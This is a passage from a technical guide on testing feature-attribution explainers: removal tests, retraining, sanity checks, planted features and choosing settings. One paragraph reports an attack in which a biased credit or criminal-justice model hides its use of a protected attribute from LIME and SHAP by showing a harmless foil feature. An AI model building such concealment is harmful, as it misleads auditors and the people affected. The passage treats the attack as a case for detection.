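At each step of both tests, they measured how far the image was from the training data, using the distance between the network's internal representation of the image and that of the nearest training image. About 80% of the insertion score came from images that were still far out of distribution, whereas most of the deletion score came from images fairly close to the training data. Insertion may therefore mainly reward explainers for quickly making the artificial starting image resemble the training data, which has little to do with how the network classified the original photograph.

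The ranking of explainers still depends on the replacement when the score is the insertion area minus the deletion area, which Blücher and colleagues proposed as a more consistent measure. Picard and colleagues found this dependence when they tested 12 explainers with 10 replacements. They suspect that the earlier tests looked stable because those tests left out the replacements that remove the most information.

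### Removing information against staying realistic

A good replacement should remove the feature's information and leave a realistic input, but these aims conflict. Picard and colleagues measured removal by how far the network's raw class scores fell. Among the standard replacements, those that removed more information also pushed the images out of distribution faster. Most were also not neutral, because the network usually still predicted some class with confidence when given an image made entirely of replacement values. A grey rectangle can therefore affect the prediction even though it looks empty to a person.

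The same conflict appears in the loan model. This example ignores the phone line and assumes that the seven combinations of the other features that occur are equally common. Replacing our applicant's job and guarantor with zeros lowers the score by 0.6, but it creates an impossible applicant. Copying both values from a random applicant lowers the score by only 0.09 on average, because just one applicant in seven has neither. Copying them from a random applicant with a clean record never creates an impossible combination, but it doesn't lower the score at all. Everyone with a clean record has a job or a guarantor, so the payment record still reveals the information that the tester was trying to remove.

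Image generators have this problem too. Picard and colleagues consider a network that recognises a husky only by the snow behind it. If the explainer correctly highlights the snow and the tester removes it, a realistic generator will fill the gap with more snow. The prediction stays the same, so the correct explanation fails the test. Removing the dog would add even more snow, and so more evidence for "husky".

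They propose computing a replacement image for each network. They search for an image that makes every value entering the network's last layer zero, while keeping the mix of spatial frequencies typical of real photographs. This image removed information more effectively than the standard replacements and stayed closer to the training data. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because both measures depend on the network's activations, which the search is designed to set to zero. The search is also not guaranteed to find the best image, and an auditor needs access to the network's internals to run it.

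### Retraining after removal

One remedy is ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019. The tester removes the pixels the explainer ranks highest from every image, trains a new classifier on the altered images and measures its accuracy, then repeats the procedure with more pixels removed. Because the new classifier was trained on altered images, a fall in accuracy can't be explained by their unfamiliarity. A steep fall is evidence in the explainer's favour.

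ROAR, however, tests a retrained model rather than the original. After the job and the guarantor are removed from every loan application, a retrained model can still learn that people with a clean record get loans. It would approve our applicant, and the test would suggest that the job and the guarantor hadn't mattered, although together they add 0.6 to the original score. ROAR measures whether the remaining features contain enough information for some model to do the task. Shanklin and colleagues therefore leave it out of their framework, which covers only tests of a fixed model.

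ROAR also takes a lot of compute, because each explainer needs its own retrained models. The retrained classifier can also learn from the pattern of missing pixels. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that classifies whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A sensible explainer highlights the object, so ROAR blanks it out. The retrained network can then use the position of the blank patch to get the right answer. Its accuracy stays high, so the sensible explainer scores poorly.

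Rong and colleagues express this leak with mutual information, written I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let C be the class, M the mask (the record of which pixels the tester removed) and x′ the altered image. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side determines how well a retrained classifier can do. On the right, I(C; x′ | M) is the information the remaining pixels give about the class once the mask is known, which is what the tester wants to measure. I(C; M) is the information the mask gives by itself. The last term subtracts what the mask would still add once the altered image is known. If every removed pixel gets a reserved colour, the mask can be read from the image, so the last term is zero and the left side includes the full leak, I(C; M).

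### Hiding the mask

Their remedy, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), replaces each removed pixel with a value interpolated from the surrounding image, plus a little noise, which makes the mask hard to recognise. Rong and colleagues found that, with ROAD, skipping the retraining made no significant difference to the results. Skipping it cuts computation by 99% and means that ROAD tests the original model.

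The main evidence for ROAD is that its rankings are more consistent. With earlier procedures, the ranking of Integrated Gradients and two smoothed versions of it depended on whether the tester removed the most or the least relevant pixels first. With ROAD, the two removal orders gave much more similar rankings. This is encouraging, but both orders can share the same error, and interpolation may leave much of a smooth region's information in place. For example, the snowy background in a photo of a husky would probably remain mostly intact.

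ROAD is also hard to use outside images because it replaces a removed value with an average of its neighbours. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, but neighbouring columns in a loan application don't, and some, such as job and payment record, can't be averaged together.

### Training the model on masked inputs

Another approach is to train the model to handle missing features before explaining it. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) gives a good reason to do this. If a normally trained model is explained using inputs unlike its training data, the explanation partly reflects accidents such as the network's random starting weights. The paper calls such explanations "socially misaligned" because people expect them to reflect what the model learned from data. It also acknowledges that training on masked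 inputs produces a different model from the one trained on the original data.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes this training a condition of faithfulness. Under its definition, a faithful attribution must predict the effects of a stated family of changes within a stated tolerance, and the model's training must have covered those changes. If the changes mask words, for example, the model must have been trained on masked text.

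If the developer deploys the model that was trained on inputs with features removed, the removal test applies to the model in use. This largely resolves the objection that the test evaluates a different model. Some language models are already close to this. For example, RoBERTa was trained to predict masked words, so its training inputs already contained the mask symbol. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) masks a growing share of RoBERTa's input words, starting with those an explainer ranks highest, and compares the model's performance with its performance when random words are masked.

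An outside auditor usually can't choose how the developer trains the model. F-Fidelity, from Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, therefore fine-tunes a copy. It works in three steps:

1. Continue training the copy on inputs with randomly chosen parts missing, up to a fixed share β of the whole.
2. For each explanation, remove a random selection of its top-ranked features, never exceeding the share β.
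3. Repeat the removal many times and measure how often the copy's prediction becomes wrong.

The training masks are random, so they contain no information about the class or the explainer, and the same copy can be used to test every explainer. The cap in step 2 keeps the number of missing features within the range the copy was trained on.

Zheng and colleagues checked the method by adding increasing amounts of noise to an explainer's attributions, which gave them a series of explainers ordered from best to worst. They then measured how well each test recovered this order when it removed the top-ranked features. In the table, 1 means the test recovered the order perfectly and −1 means it reversed the order.

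| Images and explainer | Plain removal | ROAR | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, a version of SmoothGrad | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, a version of SmoothGrad | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 |

The negative numbers mean that a tester would usually have preferred the noisier Grad-CAM maps. This problem arose only when the tester removed the top features. When the tester kept those features and removed the rest, all the methods recovered the order perfectly on these images. For a sentiment classifier on short film reviews, plain removal did as well as F-Fidelity, so the extra training isn't always worthwhile.

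The experiment assumes that the explainer was good, since adding noise to a useless attribution wouldn't make it worse. A deeper objection is that F-Fidelity tests the fine-tuned copy, not the original. An auditor can check that the copy and the original agree on real cases, but the two loan models also agreed on every real applicant and still gave different results on the removal test. A practical compromise is to run the test on both the copy and the original and investigate any explainer whose rank changes.

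### Moving the input along the attribution

*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2024) addresses a different fault in pixel removal, which is that ROAR removes each pixel completely or not at all. Suppose two images from different classes differ by 1 in one pixel, by 2 in another and hardly at all in a third. One explainer returns (1, 2, 0), which matches the difference, and another returns (2, 1, 0). A retrained classifier can separate the images until both informative pixels are gone, so its accuracy falls after two removals for either explainer, and ROAR can't distinguish the explainers. Park, Seo and colleagues argue that ROAD has the same fault.

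GOAR instead subtracts the whole attribution from the input, which moves the image a short way in the direction that the attribution marks as important. The shifted image may look unnatural, so the tester adds some noise and then makes the image realistic again with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. The tester then retrains the classifier and counts the images it misclassifies at any point as the shift grows. Park and colleagues report that GOAR agrees well with the correct answers on test problems where they are known, and they applied it to small data tables as well as images.

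Like ROAR, it tests a retrained model. It also treats an attribution as a direction in input space, which suits a gradient. But subtracting our applicant's Shapley values from their features gives (0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 1), and 0.7 is not a possible value for the guarantor feature. Even with continuous features, it is unclear what this subtraction would test, because Shapley values are shares of the score.

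### Regenerating the input for a frozen model

A generator can also be used without retraining the model. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev (2026), in *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector*, studied six systems that detect crimes and accidents in surveillance footage. They described each video as a graph of who was present, what they did and what happened as a result. They masked parts of the graph and used a diffusion model to regenerate the numerical features that the detectors take as input. The detectors stayed frozen, so the test applied to the original models.

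Removing the chains that led to an outcome changed the scores of all six detectors far more than removing the same number of random nodes. Both kinds of removal moved the regenerated features about equally far from the originals, so the size of that shift can't explain the difference. Matching the shift as well is a stronger control than matching only the number of removed features, and it would be useful in other removal tests.

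D'Amicantonio and Bondarev warn that a generator can create the effect it is supposed to measure. They trained theirs only to reconstruct the features. When they trained another version to make the masked reconstructions differ from the full ones, the detectors' scores just tracked how far the features had moved. Even in the version they preferred, the graph encoder was trained to separate masked graphs from full ones, and without that training, targeted and random removals had indistinguishable effects. They therefore interpret the score changes as dependence on the content that the graph controls, and do not claim to have removed a concept from the video.

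### Using only real cases

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) introduces AXE (ground-truth Agnostic eXplanation Evaluation), which needs no replacement values. AXE takes the n features that an explanation ranks highest for a case and finds the k real cases most similar to it on those features alone. It then predicts the model's output for the case from the model's outputs for these neighbours. The explainer gets a high score if the prediction is right for most cases. AXE needs only a table of real cases with the model's predictions, so an auditor could run it on a company's past decisions without access to the model.

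Their illustration uses four clusters of points, centred at (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2), and a model that checks only whether the first coordinate is positive. A perturbation test of an explanation at (2, 2) has to move the first coordinate past zero to change the prediction. Smaller changes have no effect, so both coordinates look useless, while larger changes are more likely to produce points where there are no data. AXE avoids this problem by measuring how accurately each coordinate predicts the model's output. Points with a similar first coordinate all get the same prediction, so the accuracy is near 1, while points with a similar second coordinate are split evenly between the two predictions, so the accuracy is about 0.5.

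AXE also distinguished true explanations from deliberately misleading ones. Rawal and colleagues recreated a known attack using models whose predictions for real cases are determined by a protected attribute, favouring men for credit or white people in criminal-justice predictions. The models behave differently on the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP generates, so the explainer reports a harmless "foil" feature. They then scored explanations that named either the protected attribute or a foil as the most important feature. In all ten set-ups, AXE scored the true explanations higher (0.96 to 1.00) than the foils (0.68 to 0.77). A test that perturbs the most important feature failed in three set-ups, and one that perturbs the unimportant features failed in seven.

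These models suited AXE unusually well, because a single feature determined every real decision. In general, AXE gives high scores to features that predict the model's output, whether or not the model uses them. If the people with a phone line are exactly those with a job, the phone line gets the same AXE score as the job. The payment record also gets a perfect score for our applicant, because everyone with a clean record gets a loan. Yet the record never decides an application under the lender's formula. Scores start at 0.1 and applicants need 0.5, but a clean record adds only 0.2.

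AXE tests the original model, but only its behaviour on real cases, and it can't separate features that always occur together. A removal test can separate them, but it uses unrealistic inputs. Running both would be informative on tabular data, especially where their results differ. Rawal and colleagues tested AXE only on tables, and similarity between single pixels in different photographs would mean very little.

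### Removing words from a language model

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Deleting a token can break the grammar and changes the position of every token after it. Replacing it with a mask symbol is safe for RoBERTa but not for models trained without that symbol, which include most models that generate text one token at a time. Even if the remaining text is fluent, the test can still be unfair because the removal may have changed the meaning. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, give the example of a negative film review containing the phrase "very little positive". Removing "very little" leaves "positive", which has the opposite meaning.

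A gentler method works on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. Zhao and Shan treated each token's attribution score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as the probability of keeping its embedding, and set the others to zero. They then measured how far the model's probabilities for the next token moved. Write Δ for this distance and Δ₀ for the distance when every embedding is zero. The soft versions of the two familiar measures are

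soft sufficiency = max(0, Δ₀ − Δ) / Δ₀

soft comprehensiveness = Δ′ / Δ₀

where Δ′ is the distance when the probabilities are reversed, so that high-scoring tokens are the most likely to go. Higher is better for both.

Huang and Chan found a serious flaw in this method. An explainer that gives higher scores overall keeps more of the text. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 tokens on average, while the usual gradient methods kept about 20. Random scores beat all six established explainers in the comparison on soft sufficiency simply because the model received more of the review.

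Huang and Chan's correction makes every explainer keep the same expected share of tokens, π. It raises all of an explanation's scores to a power α, chosen so that their average equals π. This doesn't change the tokens' ranking. For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.25 average 0.53. If π is 0.7, α is 0.5, because the square roots of the scores, 0.9 and 0.5, average 0.7. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95, without changing the language model, and report the area under the curve.

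With this control, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both of the main models tested, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, as they should. But in comprehensiveness on short film-review sentences, random scores ranked first on one model and second on the other. In general, the explainers beat random scores only when π was above about 0.5. Huang and Chan can't tell whether this is because the models need a lot of context or because the explainers put the top tokens in the wrong order.

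Huang and Chan's own explainer, Grad-ELLM, had the highest average comprehensiveness on both models. On one model, its lead depends on a single dataset of yes/no questions, where it scored 2.4. Without that dataset, it falls behind three of the other explainers. A score above 1 means that blanking part of the text changed the model's output more than blanking all of it, which suggests that the partly blanked text was itself a strange input. Huang and Chan acknowledge that text with zeroed embeddings may still differ from anything the model would normally read.

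### Options by type of data

Running the same test with at least two replacements is reasonable for most audits, provided they are chosen in advance so that nobody can pick the most flattering result. If the same explainer scores best with all of them, its lead is less likely to be due to the choice of replacement. If the best explainer changes with the replacement, the auditor should report all the results and check how far the altered inputs are from real ones.

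| Data | Reasonable options | Does it test the original model? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | a fixed reference, and values copied from real rows | yes | impossible combinations, or other columns that reveal the removed value |
| Tables of past decisions, with no access to the model | AXE | yes, but only on real cases | credit for features that the model ignores |
| Images | a fixed colour, and ROAD's noisy interpolation | yes | strange images, or information left behind |
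| Images or time series, when fine-tuning is possible | F-Fidelity, alongside plain removal | no, it tests a fine-tuned copy | the copy may rely on different features |
| Text, with a model trained on masked words | the mask symbol, compared with random masking | yes | masking far more words than in training |
| Text, with a model that writes one token at a time | zeroed embeddings with an equal share kept, compared with random scores | yes | partly blanked text may still be a strange input |
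| Video features | regeneration, compared with random removals that move the features equally far | yes | the generator may create the effect |

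## Run controls whose answer is known

Every removal test depends on the choice of replacement value. An auditor can avoid much of that difficulty by testing the explainer on a case where part of the right answer is already known. For instance, a network with random weights has learned nothing, so its explanations shouldn't match those of the trained network.

### Randomise the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two versions of this check. In the first, the tester replaces the network's weights with random ones and explains the same input again. The tester can replace the weights all at once, one layer at a time, or in a cascade from the output layer down. In the second, the tester shuffles the training labels, trains the same kind of network until it has memorised more than 95% of them, and compares its explanations with those of the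 original network. Shuffling labels also works for models without layers, such as boosted trees.

The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the network's weights were randomized, as they should. Guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced maps that barely changed even when every weight was random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a picture without using any model. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. A bird was still visible in its map after several blocks of layers had random weights, and the ranking of the scores by absolute size stayed similar. When the scores kept their signs, the rank correlation fell to zero almost at once.

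The explainer that always puts the phone line first fails this check because it returns the same list for any model. An explainer that returns random scores passes it, though it would fail any stability test. Sarpong and Commey therefore call the check necessary but not sufficient. The check is also a weak test of LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion, because they calculate their scores from the model's outputs, and those scores will almost always change when the outputs do.

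### How to compare the two explanations

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) shows that noise also distorts comparisons between serious explainers. If two maps are unrelated, the covariance σ₁₂ in the formula for structural similarity (SSIM) is zero, and the second factor shrinks to c₂/(σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂), which is usually tiny. The checks reward low similarity, so random noise gets a nearly perfect score. The gradients of deep networks behave much like noise, so explainers that use them score better than they should.

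Randomising from the top also leaves part of the model intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no change above them can make the network respond to it, so a faithful explanation should give the lake low scores both before and after randomisation. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay dominant. If one group of activations is ten times as strong as another of equal size, and its contribution is positive, Binder and colleagues' formula gives the weaker group only about a 3% chance of contributing more under random weights.

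On 1,000 photographs, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation did worse than the gradient methods when the tester randomised the network's weights, but better when the tester blurred the top-ranked patches. Binder and colleagues conclude that the randomisation check should only pass or fail explainers, not rank those that pass. Some of them had helped to invent layer-wise relevance propagation, but their argument about SSIM doesn't depend on who makes it. The blurring result doesn't prove that guided backpropagation is faithful to the network, because a map that merely outlines the object could do well whenever the network uses the object.

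Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blame the choice of images when trained and random networks produce similar maps. If a picture contains a single digit on a blank background, both networks may respond to the digit, so similar maps don't show that the explainer is at fault. They built pictures that joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a chosen group. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both halves for the random one. In the examples they display, this shows that guided backpropagation can depend on the model. They add that the revised check may be too weak to distinguish one explainer from another.

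Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, offer two revised versions. One averages each explanation over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing, and randomises from the bottom layer up. This narrowed the largest gap in SSIM between explainers only slightly, from 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. The other version randomises the whole network and measures how much more disordered the explanation becomes:

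score = (entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

The entropy is calculated from a histogram of the attribution scores and is high when the scores spread evenly over many bins. A positive result is a pass. Pure noise has about the same entropy before and after, so it scores about zero, as does an explainer whose attributions never change.

However, the entropy version can fail a correct explainer. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports that LIME and KernelSHAP gave constant maps for a fully randomised ResNet-50, because its output no longer depended on the image patches. A constant map is the right explanation of such a network, but it has zero entropy, so it would score −1.

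The test result can also depend on the measure of similarity. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes a medical image classifier with built-in explanations. After full randomisation, the old and new maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, where 1 means the maps differ at most in scale, but the overlap between their top 10% of patches was only 0.109, about what chance would give. An auditor should therefore randomise every layer with several seeds, keep the signs of the attributions, compare the overlap in top features with chance, and compare the random networks with each other. In *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a study of weather-forecasting networks, Integrated Gradients maps from random networks always resembled each other more than they resembled the trained network's maps.

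### Plant a feature that the model must use

Randomisation shows whether an explanation depends on the model, but not whether it identifies the right features. To test that, Zhou and colleagues changed the training data so that a network could succeed only by using a feature they had planted.

They first reassigned the labels, because a network trained on pictures with a watermark simply added to one class might still use the original content. With two classes, each picture keeps its label with probability r and otherwise gets the other one. At r = 0.5, the original content doesn't help predict the new label. They then altered the pictures according to the new labels, for instance by adding a watermark to one class. Any network that reliably predicts the new labels must be using the watermark or its absence.

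The test measures the share of total absolute attribution that falls where the alteration could appear. For a nearly perfect network, this share should be close to 100%. Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks on photographs of easily confused bird species, with blur, dimming, a colour shift, pixel noise or a watermark as the alteration. They tested five explainers on the 70% of runs that exceeded 95% accuracy.

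No explainer consistently came close to 100%. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the region covered 40% of the picture, compared with the 40% expected from a random map. Explainers often detected a watermark better than its absence, although the absence was just as good a reason for the network's prediction. Less visible alterations were no easier to find, which is discouraging because people can already see the obvious ones.

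When r is above 0.5, the original content is partly useful again, and no single share is correct. If Shapley values are the standard, the planted feature should get a share of at least 1.5 − r for a perfect network, or 80% at r = 0.7. Many of the maps fell below this minimum too, including some from SHAP.

A similar experiment on beer reviews tested attention weights. Zhou and colleagues assigned labels at random, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and "a" in those labeled negative. The classifier was over 97% accurate, so it had to be relying on the articles. These made up 7.9% of the words but received only 8.6% of the attention.

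### Plant a feature that the model should ignore

An explainer can also fail by assigning importance to useless features. In another version of the beer experiment, only the articles in the second half of each review matched the label, while those in the first half were randomly set to all "a" or all "the". Over 11 training runs, the useless articles received about as much attention as the useful ones.

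An auditor can run this kind of control on the deployed model itself by wrapping it in a short program that accepts one extra input column, discards it and passes the rest to the model. If the column holds random values unrelated to the other features, its correct score is zero under either meaning of v(S). Any nonzero score is an error, and an auditor should be wary of real features that score no higher. An explainer that passes this test may still divide credit incorrectly among the real features.

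Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, ask for less than an exact zero. They pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, and trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. Without the objects, the accuracy of the object network dropped from 91.1% to 9.7%, while that of the scene network rose slightly, from 94.0% to 95.5%. The pasted object should therefore receive more attribution in the first network than in the second. They used three measures:

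- the difference between the object's average attribution in the two networks
- the share of pictures in which the scene network's explanation gives the object less attribution than the scenery it covers
- the share of pictures in which adding a dog-shaped patch, adjusted to leave the output almost unchanged, moves the attribution there by less than 10%

Grad-CAM did well on all three. The plain gradient did well on the second and third but poorly on the first. Most of the other explainers gave the ineffective dog much more attribution in over 80% of the pictures.

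Yang and Kim also varied how many of the ten scene classes contained a dog. A dog helps identify the scene if it appears only in bamboo forests, but not if it appears in every class. Zhou and colleagues object that the network could always rely on the scenery alone, so a rarer dog doesn't necessarily matter more. Yang and Kim had checked this by removing the dogs, but the training data included no bamboo forests without one, so the network's errors may come from the unfamiliar picture. The test also rests on the assumption that the dog matters gradually less as more classes contain one, but removing it lowered accuracy by 14 to 21 points when up to six classes had dogs and by almost nothing from seven onward. The comparison between the object and scene networks is more reliable, because the object network could not do its task without the object.

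### Set the weights by hand

High accuracy may not show which parts of a planted feature a network uses. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) describe a network that reached 100% accuracy on pictures with relevant objects in the centre and at the edge, but had learned to use only the objects at the edge. They therefore set the weights by hand instead of learning them through training.

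Their main network, which has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, counts the pixels of several preset colours and reports the most common one. Every pixel in the coloured patches matters equally, and the background doesn't matter. They scored each attribution with F₁, which combines precision (how much of the attribution falls on relevant pixels) and recall (how much of the relevant area it covers), and set the pass mark at 0.5.

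Integrated Gradients and occlusion failed with a black reference image but passed when the reference had the true background colour, a very dark grey. LIME's result depended on the program that divided the image into patches. It failed with one program, passed with a second, and passed a stricter threshold of 0.6 with a third. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. These results help in choosing settings, but the "true" reference is easy to identify only because the researchers designed the background.

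Zhang and colleagues also used the known answers to check the removal tests, by comparing each test's ranking of the explainers with the ranking by F₁. For insertion, the rank correlation was 0.42 on the ordinary network but only 0.02 on a version that reacts unpredictably to unfamiliar colours. For deletion, the correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47. This is direct evidence that out-of-distribution inputs can make a removal test less reliable.

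### Explain a model whose contributions can be read off

An additive model is a sum of separate terms, so each term's contribution can be read from the formula. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, compared explanations with these contributions. If a term used two features together, they added the explainer's scores for both features before comparing.

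In the loan model, the job and the guarantor share a term that contributes 0.6, and the payment record contributes 0.2. The Shapley values match these contributions, with the job and the guarantor getting 0.3 each. Occlusion gives the pair 0 and the record 0.2. The usual measure of error is cosine distance, which is 0 for identical proportions and 1 for unrelated ones. It is 0 for the Shapley values and 0.68 for occlusion. But an explainer that gave the whole 0.6 to the guarantor would also get a perfect score, so the control can't test how credit is divided within a term.

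Carmichael and Scheirer tested five explainers on 2,000 artificial formulas and on additive models trained on real data. The average errors of two of them on the real data were:

| Data | Additive model | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | smooth curves | 0.001 | 0.709 |
| Boston house prices | neural network | 0.001 | 0.182 |
| Reoffending, COMPAS | smooth curves | 0.000 | 0.781 |
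| Reoffending, COMPAS | neural network | 0.001 | 0.062 |
| Credit, FICO | smooth curves | 0.003 | 0.949 |
| Credit, FICO | neural network | 0.001 | 0.193 |
| Handwritten digits, MNIST | neural network | 0.049 | 0.253 |

SHAP has an advantage here because it is designed to divide the output into contributions. LIME estimates a slope, which the researchers multiply by the feature's value. For f(x) = x² at x = 3, the contribution is 9, but a perfect local slope of 6 gives 6 × 3 = 18. A poor result for LIME is therefore a good reason not to read its coefficients as contributions, but it doesn't prove the slopes are wrong. Every explainer, including SHAP, got worse on the artificial formulas as features and interactions were added.

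### Test relations between equally accurate models

Metamorphic testing is a technique from software engineering for programs whose correct output is unknown. The tester checks that outputs are related as they should be when the input changes. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* applies it to explanations of several models that predict about equally well. The researchers trained 85 models on each of two datasets and kept those whose error was within 15% of the best, which left 16 for California house prices and 27 for wine quality. They then changed features in 50 test cases and counted how often five relations failed:

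| Expected relation | Housing, SHAP | Housing, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The top feature moves the prediction more than the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| If two models share a top feature, changing it moves both predictions the same way | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| If their top features differ, each model is more sensitive to its own | 76% | 72% | 66% | too few cases |
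| Features with scores near zero have little effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| The effects of the top two features are in proportion to their scores | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

On housing, the rank correlation between all the scores and the changes in prediction was 0.63 for SHAP and 0.71 for LIME. On wine, it was 0.29 for SHAP and 0.31 for LIME. Random attributions gave about zero, so both explainers' scores contained information about the models. The last row shows that a score twice as large does not necessarily mean an effect twice as large.

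These relations are reasonable expectations, but correct explanations can violate them. Correct Shapley values already violated the first one on the loan model. The second considers only which feature ranks first, so an explainer could correctly report a positive effect in one model and a negative effect in the other and still be counted as violating it. The researchers treat a violation as a reason to investigate.

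LIME ranked the same feature first for almost every wine model and test case. That feature may really dominate, or LIME may be hiding differences between the models, and the study can't show which. If LIME still ranked the same feature first for a model trained on shuffled labels, the explainer would be the more likely cause.

### Whether the results carry over

Most of these controls use a model that nobody will deploy, so an explainer that passes them may still fail in practice. It may find a watermark but miss a subtle combination of symptoms, or handle an additive formula but fail on a network with many feature interactions. Yang and Kim concede that passing their benchmark does not guarantee that a method works on real photographs.

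They reply that an explainer that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones. Carmichael and Scheirer argue similarly. Zhang and colleagues explain that developers usually present an explainer as suitable for a whole class of models, so one failure within that class refutes the claim.

The reply is sound, but it applies only to an explainer with particular settings, used to answer a particular question. Integrated Gradients passed in AttributionLab when only its reference was changed. A simple model also isn't always easy to explain. The hand-built colour detector responds only within one step of its target on a scale of 0 to 255. This response is probably much sharper than anything in most trained networks, and may be unusually hard for gradient methods to explain.

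Passing a control is stronger evidence when the control resembles the real task. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run", in which developers train a model that must use a known feature and test the planned explainer on it before analysing the real model. A hospital worried that its network relies on time stamps in X-rays could do this with its own images, the same kind of network and the same explainer settings. If the explainer misses a stamp that the test network must use, a heat map that doesn't highlight the stamp is poor evidence that the real network ignores it.

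## Choose settings when nothing says which choice is right

A dry run tests an explainer with the settings the developers plan to use, so someone has to choose those settings first. The standard way to choose a model's settings is to train several versions with different settings, count each version's errors on labelled cases it has not seen, and keep the best one. This doesn't work for an explainer, because no cases are labelled with the correct explanation. A removal test can stand in for the labels, but it has its own settings, such as k and the replacement value, and there are no correct answers to check those against either.

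Users therefore keep the defaults, compute until the output stops changing, derive a setting from the question they are asking, trade one desirable property against another, or tune on a test score. None of these rules works for every setting, and tuning on a test score can invalidate that test.

### Defaults and choices by eye

One advantage of keeping the defaults is that nobody can have chosen them to favor a particular result. But this relies on the developers having had a similar model and question in mind, and often they didn't. For instance, LIME's default kernel can be too wide for a local explanation.

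Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020), in *OptiLIME*, point out another harmful default. The LIME library fits its formula with a ridge penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the squared coefficients to the error that the fit minimises, with λ set to 1 by default. The penalty helps with noisy data, but LIME's data contain no noise because the model itself supplies every output. With a narrow kernel, the altered copies have so little weight that the penalty outweighs the error and pushes every coefficient towards zero. In the loan model, with a width of 0.5 and one copy of each of the 16 combinations, the penalty cuts the payment record's coefficient from 0.20 to 0.004. More copies weaken the effect, but Visani and colleagues recommend dropping the penalty.

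Copying a value from published work is no safer, because published values vary widely. Patel ran LIME with 5,000 altered copies per explanation, while *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) used ten.

Some researchers choose settings by eye. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) used 64 noisy copies for SmoothGrad, 64 steps for Integrated Gradients and 12-by-12-pixel patches for occlusion, based on an inspection of representative examples. It deliberately did not optimise any metric, which left the metrics free for the later evaluation. But people tend to prefer heat maps that look plausible, whether or not they are faithful.

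### Compute until the output settles

Users have a better rule for choosing seeds, sample counts and integration steps, because more computation brings the result closer to a definite limit. They only have to decide how close it needs to be, and the claim they are making usually determines that.

Suppose we estimate the loan applicant's Shapley values from N random orders of the features. In each order, the job receives a credit of either 0.6 or 0, with equal probability, so the standard error of its average is 0.3/√N. With 100 orders, the estimate will usually fall within 0.06 of the true 0.3, which is enough to show that the job matters more than the phone line. Halving the error requires four times as many orders, and getting within 0.02 requires about 865.

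The comparison should use a much larger budget. In an example from Sarpong and Commey, the Integrated Gradients result with 200 steps differs by less than 1% from the result with 2,000. *o-MEGA* (2025), which describes a tool that searches for good explainer settings, lists only 80 and 90 as sample counts for LIME. Comparing those two counts gives very little evidence of whether either is large enough.

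This rule can't choose a kernel width or a reference input, because those settings change what the explainer is estimating.

### Let the question choose the reference input

A refused applicant usually wants to know why the lender refused them and accepted similar people. Albini, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, build the reference input from that question. Their method, counterfactual SHAP, finds the K people in the training data who are most similar to the applicant but received the opposite decision. It uses those people as the background data and computes ordinary interventional Shapley values. It also gives each feature a direction:

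direction of feature i = sign(average of feature i among the K people − the applicant's own value)

Suppose a loan applicant has a phone line but none of the other three features. The score is 0.1, and the lender refuses the loan. Relative to the approved applicant who has all four features, the Shapley values are (−0.3, −0.3, −0.2, 0). They attribute a quarter of the drop in score to the payment record, although a clean record alone would raise the score only to 0.3 and the lender would still refuse.

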